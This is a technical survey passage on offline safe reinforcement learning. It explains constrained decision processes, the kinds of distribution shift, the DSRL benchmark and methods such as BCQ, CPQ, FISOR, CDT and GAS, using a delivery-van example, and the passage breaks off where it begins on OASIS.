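# Robustness of offline safe reinforcement learning to data quality and distribution shift

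## Offline safe reinforcement learning and the kinds of shift it can meet

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a controller learns, by trial and error, to choose actions that earn reward. In offline safe reinforcement learning, an algorithm instead works from a fixed set of recorded experience, with no further contact with the system it will control. It must produce a controller that earns as much reward as possible while keeping a separate measure of danger under a limit. The approach appeals most where experimenting is dangerous. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of medicine, where no clinician would let a half-trained system treat patients, but hospitals already hold records of past treatments. However, the finished controller has to act in a world that the records cover only in part, and that may have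 changed since they were made.

For example, a delivery company might want a self-driving van. The van's *policy* is the rule that turns each state (position, speed, nearby traffic) into an action (steering, throttle, brake) or into probabilities over actions. *Reward* measures progress along the route. The company counts *safety cost* separately, say 1 for every time step over the speed limit or off the road, and 1,000 for a collision. The *dataset* is a log of past trips, with the state, action, next state, reward and cost at every step. The *behaviour policy* is whoever drove those trips, usually a mixture of many drivers.

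### The constrained decision problem

The standard model here is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). It has a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a) for reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s, a distribution over starting states, a reward function and a cost function. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. One run from start to finish is an episode, or trajectory, τ. If R(τ) is the sum of its rewards and C(τ) the sum of its costs, the task is to find the policy that solves

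maximise E[R(τ)] subject to E[C(τ)] ≤ κ,

where E is the average over the episodes that the policy would produce and κ is the cost limit. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, review seven common ways of writing the safety constraint and count this among the most popular. They put its popularity down to convenience: cost adds up over time just as reward does, so the mathematics built for reward carries over.

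The Lagrangian method turns the constraint into a penalty and maximises E[R(τ)] − λ(E[C(τ)] − κ), where the multiplier λ ≥ 0 rises while the estimated cost exceeds κ and falls when the cost is below it. Offline, the algorithm cannot measure the new policy's cost, so it has to set λ using an estimate from the logs. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Feasibility-Guided Diffusion Model*, warn that small errors can then spread between the reward estimate, the cost estimate and the policy until training becomes unstable.

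### Average limits and hard constraints

Policies with very different risks can meet the same limit on average cost. Suppose the limit, κ, is 20. One van speeds for 20 steps on every trip. Another makes 49 faultless trips and has a collision on the fiftieth, so its average cost is (49 × 0 + 1,000) / 50 = 20. Both meet the constraint, and nothing in the CMDP objective favours the van that never crashes.

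Since costs cannot be negative, Markov's inequality says that the probability of an episode costing x or more is at most κ/x, so no policy that meets the limit can collide on more than 1 trip in 50. The second van collides at exactly that rate. Setting κ = 20 means accepting this rate as tolerable, even though no one has considered whether it is.

Zheng and colleagues call the average limit a *soft constraint* and consider it unacceptable for safety-critical industrial use. They instead use a *hard constraint*, under which the policy must never enter an unsafe state. Formally, they require h(s) ≤ 0 at every step, where h(s) is positive when state s violates the constraint. No policy can meet this requirement from some states. For example, a van doing 80 km/h ten metres behind a stationary lorry will hit it whatever the policy does. Zheng and colleagues therefore distinguish *feasible* states,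 from which at least one policy can avoid every future violation, from infeasible ones. They seek reward in feasible states and the smallest possible violation in infeasible states.

Keeping the average form and setting κ to zero would exclude almost every policy in practice, because a learned cost estimate is hardly ever exactly zero. In theory, it is nearly equivalent to requiring the cost to always be zero, because a non-negative cost that averages zero is almost always zero.

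The *chance constraint* lies between the two and caps the probability that an episode contains any unsafe state. Wachi and colleagues use the fact that this probability never exceeds the expected number of unsafe steps. A limit of 0.02 expected unsafe steps per trip thus guarantees that at most 2% of trips contain one, but a limit of 20 guarantees nothing, because a probability can't exceed 1 anyway. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the same idea to a horizon T and a tolerated probability δ. It assigns a cost of 1 − δ/(T+1) to each unsafe state and −δ/(T+1) to each safe one, then requires the total expected cost to be zero or less. If later steps are not discounted, any policy that meets this limit also meets the chance constraint. The limit also excludes some policies that meet the chance constraint.

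Experiments in the field mostly measure average cost, even when the method being tested aims for a stricter kind of safety. For example, Keswani, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance*, train their policy with estimates of state-by-state feasibility but evaluate it on average cost so the results can be compared with earlier work. They acknowledge that these results do not demonstrate state-by-state safety.

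### Five things that can shift

Researchers use "distribution shift" as the general name for what can make an offline policy fail. The term could refer to at least five different events, and a method that handles one may not help with another.

The learned policy may reach situations that the data do not cover. A van that only repeats the logged drivers' actions cannot do better than they did, so an improved policy has to depart from the log at some point, and its reward and cost must then be estimated by extrapolation. Extrapolation errors compound. Levine and colleagues consider an imitator that learns from perfect labels and errs with probability e on states like those in the log. Over an episode of H steps, its expected number of mistakes can grow as H²e, because one mistake may lead to unfamiliar states where it keeps making mistakes until the episode ends. If the imitator could also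 collect correct labels for the states it reaches by its own driving, the number would grow only as He. For H = 100 and e = 1/10,000, H²e is 1 and He is 0.01.

Optimisation makes this worse, because an algorithm that searches all actions for the one with the lowest estimated danger tends to find an *out-of-distribution action* whose danger it has underestimated. Such an action rarely or never appears in the log for that state. For example, if no driver ever overtook on a certain bend, the log has no data to correct an estimate that overtaking there is harmless. Many offline methods therefore add a second constraint to the CMDP, D(π‖π_β) ≤ ε, which limits how far the learned policy π can be from the behaviour policy π_β.

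The mix of behaviour policies can also change while the roads stay the same and every label stays correct, for example when the log comes from couriers on piece rates instead of salaried drivers. A dataset dominated by fast, unsafe trips is called a *tempting dataset*, and one dominated by slow, careful trips is called a *conservative* dataset. The same algorithm may learn a reckless policy from the first and an overly cautious one from the second.

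Labels can also be wrong. If a sensor misses a collision, or someone records a reckless trip as a clean one, dangerous driving enters the log labelled as safe and rewarding. Keeping the policy close to the data does not protect against this, because the data contains the dangerous behaviour.

The environment can also change. Rain, worn brakes or a heavier load alter the transition probabilities, which is called *dynamics shift*, and a new depot at the top of a hill alters the starting states. The usual formulation of the offline problem, such as that of Levine and colleagues, omits these changes and assumes that the policy is deployed in the same decision process that produced the data. A van could copy its drivers perfectly and still crash on ice because it allows a braking distance that was right for dry asphalt. If the training data come from a simulator, some dynamics shift is probably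 present from the start of deployment.

Finally, the cost limit may change. If the city tightens its rules, the company may lower κ from 40 to 10. The log and the road stay the same, but a policy trained to keep its cost within 40 won't necessarily keep it within 10.

These events can occur together. Ice makes the van skid in ways that no log contains, so dynamics shift often brings the extrapolation problem with it. But the extrapolation problem also arises when the world doesn't change, and it is what most authors mean by "distribution shift". *Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL* (2026) uses the term for actions outside the behaviour policy's range, and *Q-learning Penalized Transformer for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses it for the learned policy's departure from the behaviour policy. *HOFLON* (2025), which deals with start-ups and changes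 of product grade in process plants, applies it to the difficulty of valuing state–action pairs missing from the plant's history, although ageing equipment can also change a plant's dynamics. According to *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026), most of the literature treats offline learning only as a distribution-shift problem. That work adds the problem of hidden confounders, which are unrecorded factors that influenced both the logged action and its outcome. So a claim that a method "handles distribution shift" usually doesn't establish how it would perform on ice, with bad labels or under a new limit.

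### The DSRL benchmark

Most of the comparative evidence comes from one benchmark, DSRL (Datasets for Safe Reinforcement Learning), which Liu, Guo and colleagues introduced in *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023; journal version 2024). It has 38 tasks and over 75,000 trajectories from three simulators. Safety-Gymnasium supplies 21 tasks, in which robots move among obstacles or run under a speed limit. Bullet-Safety-Gym supplies 8 similar tasks with shorter episodes. The other 9 come from MetaDrive, a driving simulator that assigns a cost to collisions, leaving the road and speeding, much as the delivery company does.

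The trajectories come from artificial controllers. Liu and colleagues trained most of these controllers online with several safe reinforcement learning algorithms, changing the cost limit step by step. For the driving tasks, they varied the aggressiveness of a standard model of driver behaviour. They then pooled the trajectories and deleted near-duplicates, so the remaining ones cover a wide range of combinations of total reward and total cost. A real fleet's log would probably contain thousands of similar, ordinary trips and very few near the edges of that range.

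Three filters let users degrade the data on purpose:

- A density filter thins the dataset.
- A discarding filter removes chosen regions of it. Deleting the high-reward half of the low-cost trajectories leaves a tempting dataset, and deleting the high-reward half of the high-cost ones leaves a low-reward, conservative one.
- A noise filter relabels a share of the high-cost trajectories, up to 10% in the published experiments, as cheap and highly rewarding.

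The safety score is the *normalised cost*, a policy's measured cost divided by the limit κ, and a value above 1 is a violation. (Reward has its own scale, from the lowest to the highest return on record for the task.) The score therefore depends on the limit. The 2024 experiments set κ at 10, 20 and 40 for Bullet-Safety-Gym and MetaDrive and at 20, 40 and 80 for Safety-Gymnasium. Keswani and colleagues follow Zheng and colleagues in using 5 and 10. A policy with a cost of 8 per episode scores 0.4 at a limit of 20, 0.8 at 10 and 1.6 at 5, so scores from different papers are comparable only if the limits are the same.

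Each figure in the 2024 results also averages over 180 episodes, across three cost limits and three random seeds with 20 episodes for each combination. An algorithm that scored 1.8 at the strictest limit, 0.6 at the middle one and 0.3 at the loosest would average 0.9 and pass as safe. Averaging over training runs can hide failures in the same way. On one Safety-Gymnasium task, in which a simulated car drives to goals past hazards, Keswani and colleagues report a normalised cost of 0.65 with a standard deviation of 1.10 across three training runs, and class the method as safe. Costs cannot be negative, so a spread that wide means at least one of the three runs broke the limit.

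Rare accidents are even harder to catch. The van that collides once in 50 trips has about a two-in-three chance (0.98²⁰) of completing 20 test episodes with a cost of zero. Its 1,000-point collision is hypothetical, and the highest episode cost in DSRL's data is 400, but one episode in 20 at that cost, with the rest at zero, would also average 20 per episode.

For the question of shift, the most important feature of DSRL is that researchers score each policy in the same simulator that produced its dataset, so the dynamics do not change between the data and the test. Liu and colleagues also tuned their algorithms through trial runs in these simulators, to see each one at its best, and they acknowledge that how to tune without such access is still an open research problem. The delivery company would have to solve this problem because it has only its logs.

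DSRL therefore tests extrapolation in every task, and uses the filters to test changes in the behaviour mix and wrong labels. It only partly covers a moving cost limit. In the 2024 comparison, only the Constrained Decision Transformer, a sequence model that takes the target cost as an input, can handle a new κ without retraining from scratch. DSRL does not test changed dynamics, and Liu and colleagues list environmental change as a topic for future work.

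### Four views on where safety should come from

There are four views on how to keep a policy safe under shift. The first is to keep the policy close to behaviour that the log supports and to apply *pessimism*, which treats whatever the log does not cover as worse or more dangerous than estimated. The second is to select, reweight or generate trajectories before any policy learns from them. The third is to train the policy against changed environments, usually an *uncertainty set* of transition models, so that training includes conditions such as ice. The fourth is to test the policy after training and use a *safety filter*, which checks each proposed action at run time and replaces the unsafe ones.

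These approaches can be combined. *Q-learning Penalized Transformer for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* describes work on the data as complementary to work on model design. Keswani and colleagues penalise departures from the logged action during training and add a check at run time. In operation, their system draws several candidate actions, discards those that a learned hazard estimate marks as unsafe, and takes the most rewarding of the rest, or the least hazardous if none passes. They state that this reduces violations without eliminating them. Both safeguards also rely on the same log, so a change since the recording, such as ice on the road, could cause both to fail.

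## The case for staying close to the data

A policy that takes only actions covered by the log gives up any reward that untried actions might have brought, but its reward and cost can be estimated from recorded outcomes rather than guesses.

### How one bad guess captures a policy

Most offline methods train a *critic*, Q(s, a), which estimates the total future reward from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. A second critic, Q_c, does the same for cost. Training moves Q(s, a) towards the target

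r + γ Q(s′, π(s′)),

where r is the recorded reward, s′ is the recorded next state, π(s′) is the action the policy would take there, and γ (the discount factor) is a number slightly below 1 that gives later steps less weight. The log supplies r and s′. But if no driver ever took the action π(s′) in s′, its value is a guess, and the guess enters the target. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, named the resulting mistake *extrapolation error*.

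Suppose the delivery van is behind a tractor on a bend. The logged drivers either followed the tractor, worth 10 in future reward, or pulled over, worth 6, and none overtook. Overtaking there is worth 2, but the critic extrapolates from straight roads and estimates 14, so the policy overtakes. The error then spreads to earlier states, and the policy will favour roads that lead to the tractor. With γ = 0.9 and a reward of 1 per step, the state just before this one gets a value of 1 + 0.9 × 14 = 13.6, although it is worth only 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10 under the best logged behaviour.

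This can happen even if the guesses aren't optimistic on average. If five untried manoeuvres are each truly worth 8, and a critic errs by +3 or −3 on each, independently and with equal probability, the chance that at least one scores 11, and so beats following the tractor, is 1 − (1/2)⁵, or about 97%. An online learner would try the manoeuvre, see the result and correct the estimate, but an offline learner can't try it, so the error stays.

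Fujimoto and colleagues tested DDPG, a standard algorithm that learns from stored experience, on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. In one test, two DDPG agents trained side by side on identical data, but only one of them chose the actions that produced the data. The other performed much worse in every trial. In another test, an agent trained on a million steps recorded from a trained expert. The agent soon began choosing actions the expert never took, its value estimates diverged, and it failed to learn. An expert's log contains few bad actions, so it provides little evidence to correct an overestimate of their value.

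### Why an underestimated cost is worse than an overestimated reward

If the reward critic overrates a manoeuvre and the cost critic is right, the van collects less reward than expected but still meets its limit, because a manoeuvre that is too costly stays excluded whatever its estimated reward. Overestimating the cost also only loses reward. But if the cost critic underestimates the cost, the constraint stops working, and the Lagrangian method makes the problem worse. For example, with a limit of κ = 20, a true expected cost of 35 and an estimate of 12, the algorithm calculates 8 units of slack that don't exist, lowers the multiplier λ, and trains the policy to take more risk.

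Designers treat reward and cost critics differently. A common precaution against overestimating reward is to train two reward critics and use the lower estimate. *Constraints Penalized Q-learning for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Zhan and Zhu, 2021) uses this method for reward but not for cost, because the lower of two cost estimates would tend to be too low. Keswani and colleagues train two hazard critics and use the higher estimate.

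### What staying inside the log guarantees

The strongest argument for staying close to the data is a theorem by Fujimoto and colleagues. They call a policy *batch-constrained* if every state–action pair it can reach appears in the log. When an action taken in a given state always has the same result, one recorded example is enough to know that result. In this setting, the log determines a policy's exact value for every possible reward function if and only if the policy is batch-constrained. A safety cost is mathematically another reward function, so the theorem covers cost too.

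Fujimoto and colleagues also prove that learning restricted to logged actions finds the best batch-constrained policy, which does at least as well as the logged drivers from any state in the log. This policy can do better than every driver by combining parts of their trips, following one driver up to a junction and another after it.

When outcomes are random, as on real roads, exact evaluation requires the recorded frequencies to match the true ones, which may take infinitely many samples. If a bend causes a collision once in 1,000 passes, a log with 100 passes has about a 90% chance of containing none. The theorem also doesn't cover a road whose behaviour has changed since the recording. And because steering angles are continuous, the exact same action hardly ever recurs, so practical methods can only require actions to be similar to those in the log.

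Batch-Constrained deep Q-learning (BCQ), which Fujimoto and colleagues built on the theorem, finds such actions with a generative model trained to imitate the log. In each state, BCQ samples n candidate actions from this model, uses a second network to adjust each by at most Φ, and takes the one the critic rates highest. The values of n and Φ determine how far the policy can stray from the logged actions. BCQ is plain imitation with one candidate and no adjustment, and it becomes ordinary Q-learning, which picks the highest-valued action of all, when candidates and adjustments are unlimited.

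### The objection that the data may be unsafe

The obvious way to make BCQ safe is to add a cost critic and a Lagrange multiplier, which gives BCQ-Lagrangian (BCQ-Lag). Xu and colleagues object that staying close to the logged data can conflict with keeping the cost under the limit. Suppose half the logged trips have a cost of 10, the other half have a cost of 60, and the limit is 20. A policy that reproduces this mixture will have an average cost of 35, which is over the limit.

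Part of the problem is how researchers measure closeness. They usually use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares how often two policies choose each action. If a share p of drivers brake in some state and the learned policy always brakes there, the divergence in that state is ln(1/p), which is 0.69 if half the drivers brake and 4.6 if one in 100 does. A limit of 0.5 would therefore rule out always braking, even where half the drivers brake. Such a limit keeps the policy close to what most drivers did, whether or not that was safe.

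Xu and colleagues saw a related problem when training BEAR-Lagrangian, a close relative of BCQ-Lag. BEAR-Lagrangian has one multiplier for cost and another for divergence. The multipliers rose in turns as the algorithm tried to satisfy one constraint and then the other, and the reward had less and less influence. Training only on the safe trips would remove the conflict, but it would also discard all the information in the log about earning high reward.

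Defenders of this view reply that staying close to the data and acting safely are separate requirements. Coverage determines which estimates the algorithm can trust, and the cost critic then separates safe actions from unsafe ones among the actions the data covers. Unsafe trips help with this, since the critic can't learn what leads to a collision from a log that contains none. Three older methods apply this idea in different ways.

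Constraints-penalised Q-learning (CPQ), the method of Xu and colleagues, drops the limit on divergence and treats unfamiliar actions as unsafe. It first trains a conditional variational autoencoder (CVAE), a generative model that turns each logged action into a code in a "latent" space, with familiar actions near the centre. An action whose code lies too far out counts as out-of-distribution. CPQ then has three steps:

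1. It fits the cost critic to the log, with an extra term that raises the estimated cost of out-of-distribution actions until it exceeds 1.5 times the limit.
2. When it updates the reward critic, it counts future reward only if the next action's estimated cost is within the limit. Otherwise it enters zero, which is the most pessimistic value possible because rewards here are never negative.
3. It trains the policy to maximise estimated reward, again counting any action over the limit as zero.

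For the van behind the tractor, overtaking now has an estimated cost of at least 30, so its estimated reward of 14 counts as zero. The reward for a logged manoeuvre with a cost of 60 also counts as zero, while following the tractor keeps its reward of 10. The policy can also choose a safe action that only a few drivers took, because nothing penalises a rare action if it is familiar enough.

Xu and colleagues tested CPQ on three simulated robots, with motor torque as the cost and logs drawn half from a safe policy and half from an unsafe one. CPQ earned more reward than BCQ-Lag and stayed within the cost limit. It was sometimes too cautious because the detector mistakenly flagged familiar actions. Their convergence theorem bounds the *estimated* cost, so the true cost still depends on the critic. Later tests have been much less favourable. CPQ exceeded the limit on eight of the nine Safety-Gymnasium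 tasks that Keswani and colleagues report.

*COptiDICE* (2022) avoids asking about unseen actions altogether. It works with the share of time, d(s, a), that a policy spends on each state–action pair, and looks for a weight w(s, a) that turns the log's share into the new policy's share. A weight of 2 means that the new policy does something twice as often as the log, and a weight of 0 means that it never does. *Semi-gradient DICE for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) sets out the underlying problem, which is to maximise

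E[w(s, a) r(s, a)] − α E[f(w(s, a))],

where both averages run over the log, f penalises weights that distort the log, and α sets the strength of the penalty. The weights must also describe something a van can physically do. For instance, they cannot put the van on a fast straight without also putting it on the bend that leads there. COptiDICE adds a limit on the weighted cost. Since a weight only multiplies what the log contains, a pair that never occurs gets no share whatever its weight. To avoid underestimating cost, the method also tilts the sample towards transitions that contribute more cost, with a penalty on the size of the tilt.

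*Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) treats the problem as imitation. *CORMA* (2026), which extends the idea to several constraints, describes how the constrained decision transformer (CDT) works. For each of the last K steps of a trip, the model receives the state, the reward still to come and the cost still to come, and it learns to predict what the driver did next. At deployment, the operator enters a target reward and a cost budget. If the budget is 20 and the van incurs a cost of 3, the model receives a remaining budget of 17 at the next step.

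CDT has no critic, so it never bases one estimate on another. However, it learns from the outcomes of logged trips, which depend partly on luck. Suppose a driver overtakes on blind bends and crashes on one trip in 50. The other 49 trips enter the log with high reward and zero cost, which is what an ambitious operator would request. A cost critic with enough data would average the cost over all 50 trips. An operator can also go outside the data by requesting a combination of reward and cost that no logged trip achieved.

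### Learning where a hard constraint can be kept

All these methods limit average cost. Zheng and colleagues extend the argument to hard constraints with FISOR (Feasibility-Guided Safe Offline RL), which learns the feasible region from the logged data.

FISOR assigns h = −1 to a safe state and h = 25 to an unsafe one. The hazard of a state, V_h(s), is the worst value of h that the van will meet from there under the policy that best avoids danger, so a state is feasible if V_h(s) ≤ 0. Computing this exactly would require the transition probabilities. FISOR instead trains a hazard critic on logged transitions with the target

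(1 − γ) h(s) + γ max(h(s), V_h(s′)).

The state's hazard should equal that of its safest action, but searching over all actions would again find unseen ones whose danger is underestimated. FISOR therefore fits V_h(s) only to the logged actions, and penalises V_h nine times as heavily for being above an action's hazard as for being below it. This pushes V_h(s) towards the lowest hazard among the actions that drivers took.

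Zheng and colleagues train the hazard critic, the reward critic and the policy in separate stages, so errors can't circulate between them. The policy is a diffusion model, which refines random noise into an action over several steps. It learns to imitate the logged actions, giving more weight to high-reward actions in feasible states and low-hazard actions in infeasible ones. Each state has only one goal, so the method needs no multiplier to balance reward against safety.

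The discount factor can make the method miss distant crashes, though. If a crash is unavoidable but k steps away, applying the target repeatedly gives V_h = 26γᵏ − 1. This falls below zero once k is large enough, and the method then wrongly marks the state as feasible. With γ = 0.9 this happens when the crash is 31 or more steps away, and with γ = 0.99 when it is 325 or more. A van crash is rarely unavoidable 325 steps ahead, but failure in a slower system, such as a chemical reactor that is gradually overheating, might be.

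Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, criticise discounted hazards on these grounds and replace them with yes-or-no labels, which don't fade with distance. They label a state viable for k steps if enough of the logged behaviour from it leads, without a violation, to a state that is viable for k − 1 steps. They prove that, for deterministic systems and a sufficiently accurate classifier, the learned region excludes every state from which a violation is unavoidable and includes any region where the logged behaviour was likely enough to stay without a violation.

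Tao, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation*, score each state–action pair by the worst discounted cost in the following H steps, assuming that any state from which a violation is unavoidable leads to one within a known horizon. They use the scores to train a classifier, generate extra actions by sampling and perturbing logged ones, and pick out those that are unsafe or unfamiliar. They then raise the estimated cost of these actions and lower their estimated reward. CPQ raises only the cost and relies on a cut-off to cancel the reward, so an error in the cost critic can leave a dangerous action with its full estimated reward. Lowering the reward estimate as well gives some protection against that.

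These methods work only if the log contains a safe action. If every driver took a bend at 90 km/h, no weighting or filter can produce a policy that takes it at 60. CPQ would score both speeds as zero, 60 because it is unlike the logged data and 90 because it exceeds the cost limit, which leaves no basis for choosing between them. FISOR would mark the approach to the bend as infeasible and imitate the least hazardous of the fast drivers, even though slowing down was possible.

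### Putting safety before reward

Several recent methods learn which actions are safe before optimising for reward. In *Latent Safety-Constrained Policy Approach for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Koirala, Jiang and colleagues (2024) train a conditional variational autoencoder (CVAE) on the logged data, giving more weight to low-cost actions. Codes near the centre of the latent space therefore decode into low-cost actions similar to those in the data. A second network then searches these codes for high reward. Because it chooses codes rather than actions, it can reach an unfamiliar action only if the decoder produces one.

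*LexiSafe* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a *lexicographic* ordering, in which a lower goal matters only once the higher ones are met. It trains one network first to minimise cost and then to maximise reward, staying close to the data in both phases. A version for several costs could put collisions before traffic rules and traffic rules before comfort. Because the second phase can overwrite what the network learned in the first, *LexiSafe* adds a cost penalty whose weight rises when cost exceeds the limit. The strict ordering therefore partly depends on the same kind of multiplier as BCQ-Lag, although training starts from a safer policy.

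*Reward-Safety Balance in Offline Safe RL via Diffusion Regularization* (Guo, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) introduces Diffusion-Regularized Constrained Offline RL (DRCORL), which improves the model of the logged behaviour. If some logged drivers pass an obstacle on the left and others on the right, a crude model may average the two paths and steer into the obstacle. DRCORL uses a diffusion model to capture such mixtures, then trains a simpler, faster policy to stay near one of the modes. When the update that raises reward conflicts with the one that lowers cost, DRCORL removes the conflicting part of each before combining them.

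Guo and colleagues also prove a bound that shows how much closeness alone can guarantee. The learned policy's expected cost is at most the behaviour policy's cost plus

(c_max + γ ε_adv) √(2 ε_dist) / (1 − γ)²,

where c_max is the largest cost of one step, ε_dist bounds the KL divergence between the two policies, and ε_adv depends on the cost critic. They read this as a guarantee that the policy is at least as safe as the drivers. Try it with γ = 0.99, c_max = 1 and ε_adv = 0. No policy's discounted cost can exceed 100, but a small divergence of 0.01 already gives an extra term of about 1,414. Getting that term down to 10 would take a divergence of 0.0000005. Besides, the bound starts from the drivers' own cost, so if they averaged 60, it can't show that the policy meets a limit of 20. That depends on the cost critic.

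Keswani and colleagues' latent feasibility guidance keeps FISOR's feasible region but changes how the policy learns from it. FISOR, like several of these methods, weights each logged action by exp(A/τ), where A is the action's estimated advantage over typical behaviour in that state and τ is a constant. If the estimate of A is too high by 5τ, the weight is about 148 times too large, and a few misjudged actions can dominate training. In practice, researchers cap the weights, but then all actions at the cap count equally. Keswani and colleagues instead move each imitated action a small step in the direction that raises estimated reward, or lowers estimated hazard if the state is infeasible. When they restored the exponential weights on two tasks, the safety cost exceeded the limit at several points during training, which had not happened without those weights.

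To address the objection about unsafe data, they exclude logged actions that look unsafe in a feasible state from the policy's training, so the policy stays close only to the remaining actions. They also vary how closely the policy follows the data at run time. The system samples widely from the latent space when it is far from danger. As the estimated hazard rises, it samples nearer the centre, where the decoder produces the most typical actions.

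### The survival instinct

In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) make the more surprising claim that pessimism can produce safe behaviour without any safety signal, and even with the wrong rewards. They took standard logs for Hopper, where the robot should run forward without falling, and replaced the rewards with zeros, random numbers, or the true rewards multiplied by −1. The offline algorithm ATAC, trained on these logs, often did much better than the policy that collected the data, and sometimes better than it did with the true rewards. Its robots also stayed upright for longer. Li and colleagues report similar effects for five algorithms across dozens of datasets.

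In a small grid world used as an example, an agent should reach a key and avoid lava. Trips in the log that touched the lava stopped early, while an agent that reached the key could stay there indefinitely. The learning algorithm subtracts a penalty proportional to 1/√n from the value of an action seen n times, so one seen once loses 100 times as much as one seen 10,000 times. It also gives the lowest possible value to whatever follows the end of a short trip. Lava therefore leads to the worst outcome and the key to the best, even if every reward is zero. The algorithm found the key with all three kinds of wrong reward. Plain imitation failed because it copied common actions in the log regardless of where they led.

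Li and colleagues prove that, in general, a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm behaves as if it were solving a CMDP with an implicit cost of 1 for any state–action pair outside the data, 0 for any pair inside it, and a cost limit of zero. They call this the survival instinct. The policy will also do its real task well under two further conditions. The data must cover the states and actions that the best policy would visit, and they must have a *positive bias*, which means that policies that stay within the data and score well on the wrong reward also do well on the true one. Such a bias is common where people collect data carefully, for example when only qualified drivers take part or a supervisor stops a trip before it goes wrong.

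"Safe" in this theorem means staying within the data, so the van is safe only if every state in the log is safe. DSRL's logs contain unsafe trips by design, and a real fleet's log probably does too. Early stopping may not help either. A collision ends a trip but speeding doesn't, so reckless trips that avoid a crash can be as long as careful ones, and the survival instinct doesn't favor the careful ones. Telling them apart still requires a cost critic or a feasible region, and either one depends on correct cost labels.

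Li and colleagues warn that the bias can also be negative, in which case even the correct reward won't produce the right behaviour. They also found that broader data, which researchers usually want, can make a policy more sensitive to wrong rewards, because the policy has more ways to stay within the data. They suggest that engineers could collect or filter data so that any policy that stays within it behaves well.

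## The case for selecting, reweighting and generating data

Keeping a policy close to its data makes the policy's safety depend on what the data contain. On the second view, engineers should therefore change the data first. If they select, reweight or generate data to favour the behaviour they want, staying close to the data no longer conflicts with driving safely.

In *OASIS*, Yao, Cen and colleagues (2024) use the term *safe dataset mismatch* for the problem that arises when a policy stays close to a tempting or conservative dataset. They define both kinds relative to π*, the policy that earns the most reward within the cost limit. A tempting policy earns more reward than π*, so it must break the limit. A conservative policy has less reward and less cost than π*. Yao and colleagues expect the problem to be common because people rarely have an optimal policy to collect data with.

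### Keeping only the safe trips

The simplest remedy is to delete every trip whose cost exceeds κ, so that a policy can copy the rest without breaking the limit.

However, deleting whole trips wastes data. If a courier drives well for 280 steps and then speeds for 30, deleting the trip discards the good driving too. *Q-learning Penalized Transformer for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* raises this objection and instead keeps every trip, training a sequence model to imitate them with two extra terms that favour actions with high estimated reward and low estimated cost. Safety then depends on the cost critic again. The method also builds its cost targets from the lower of two estimates, a choice that Xu and colleagues avoided for cost.

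Filtering also hides risks that only sometimes cause harm. If a driver overtakes on blind bends and crashes on one trip in 50, the filter deletes the crash and keeps the 49 trips without one, so a cost critic trained on the filtered log would estimate a cost of zero. It is therefore safer to filter only the data that the policy imitates and to train the cost critic on the full log.

### Reweighting, and where it stops working

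Reweighting keeps all the trips but samples the better ones more often. Yao and colleagues tried giving each trip τ a weight proportional to

exp(α₁R(τ)² + α₂(C(τ) − κ)²),

with both constants set to 1. Every step of a trip gets the same weight. (As printed, the formula favours trips far from the limit on either side, so with κ = 20 a trip with a cost of 40 gets the same boost as one with a cost of zero.) Reweighting worked when the dataset covered the full range of reward and cost, but not on a tempting dataset, where the necessary examples were missing.

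If only 10 of 1,000 trips are safe, giving each of them a weight of 99 and the rest a weight of 1 makes half of all samples safe but adds no new trips. The usual formula for effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², gives about 40, so the reweighted log is about as informative as 40 equally weighted trips. If the 10 safe trips involve a manoeuvre that causes a collision once in 50 trips, there is an 82% chance that none of them includes a collision.

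### Recombining parts of trips

Even when no complete trip is both fast and safe, the log may contain fast, safe stretches of different trips. In *GAS*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) aim to combine these stretches with a method called Goal-Assisted Stitching. The method is motivated by a weakness of CDT, whose labels count costs through to the end of the trip. If a driver speeds near the end, even the good driving at the start gets a high-cost label.

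GAS instead calculates the reward and cost of every stretch of a trip, from each step to each later one, so a 300-step trip provides 300 × 301 / 2 = 45,150 examples instead of 300. One network is trained on these examples to estimate the highest reward achievable from a given state within a given number of steps and a given cost allowance. A second estimates the cost that comes with that reward. Taking the maximum would select lucky stretches, so GAS uses expectile regression, which penalises errors in one direction more than in the other and therefore estimates a high outcome rather than the highest. The policy receives both estimates as its goals, so it depends less on an operator's targets.

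GAS also varies the allowance during training. A stretch with a total cost of 5 also satisfies any higher allowance, so GAS pairs it with random allowances between 5 and the maximum. Finally, GAS rebalances the data, because most steps have both low reward and low cost. It builds a second dataset from the top q% of rewards at each cost level and draws a fixed share of its training samples from there.

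Liu and colleagues tested GAS on 12 DSRL tasks with limits at 10%, 20% and 30% of each task's maximum cost. GAS was the only one of nine methods whose average normalised cost was below 1 on every task. On the eight Bullet-Safety-Gym tasks, it averaged a cost of 0.67 and a reward of 0.66, while CDT averaged a cost of 1.12 and a reward of 0.67. However, GAS's average cost over the three limits was between 0.96 and 0.99 on three of the 12 tasks, so it may well have exceeded the strictest limit on some tasks.

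GAS imitates only logged actions, so it can't help in situations where no logged driver drove safely. Stitching also assumes that the recorded state includes everything that affects the outcome. If the log omits whether the road was wet, GAS may combine the approach to a corner recorded in the rain with fast cornering recorded on a dry road.

### Generating trips to order

OASIS, the method of Yao and colleagues, uses a diffusion model to generate new stretches of driving with a chosen cost and reward.

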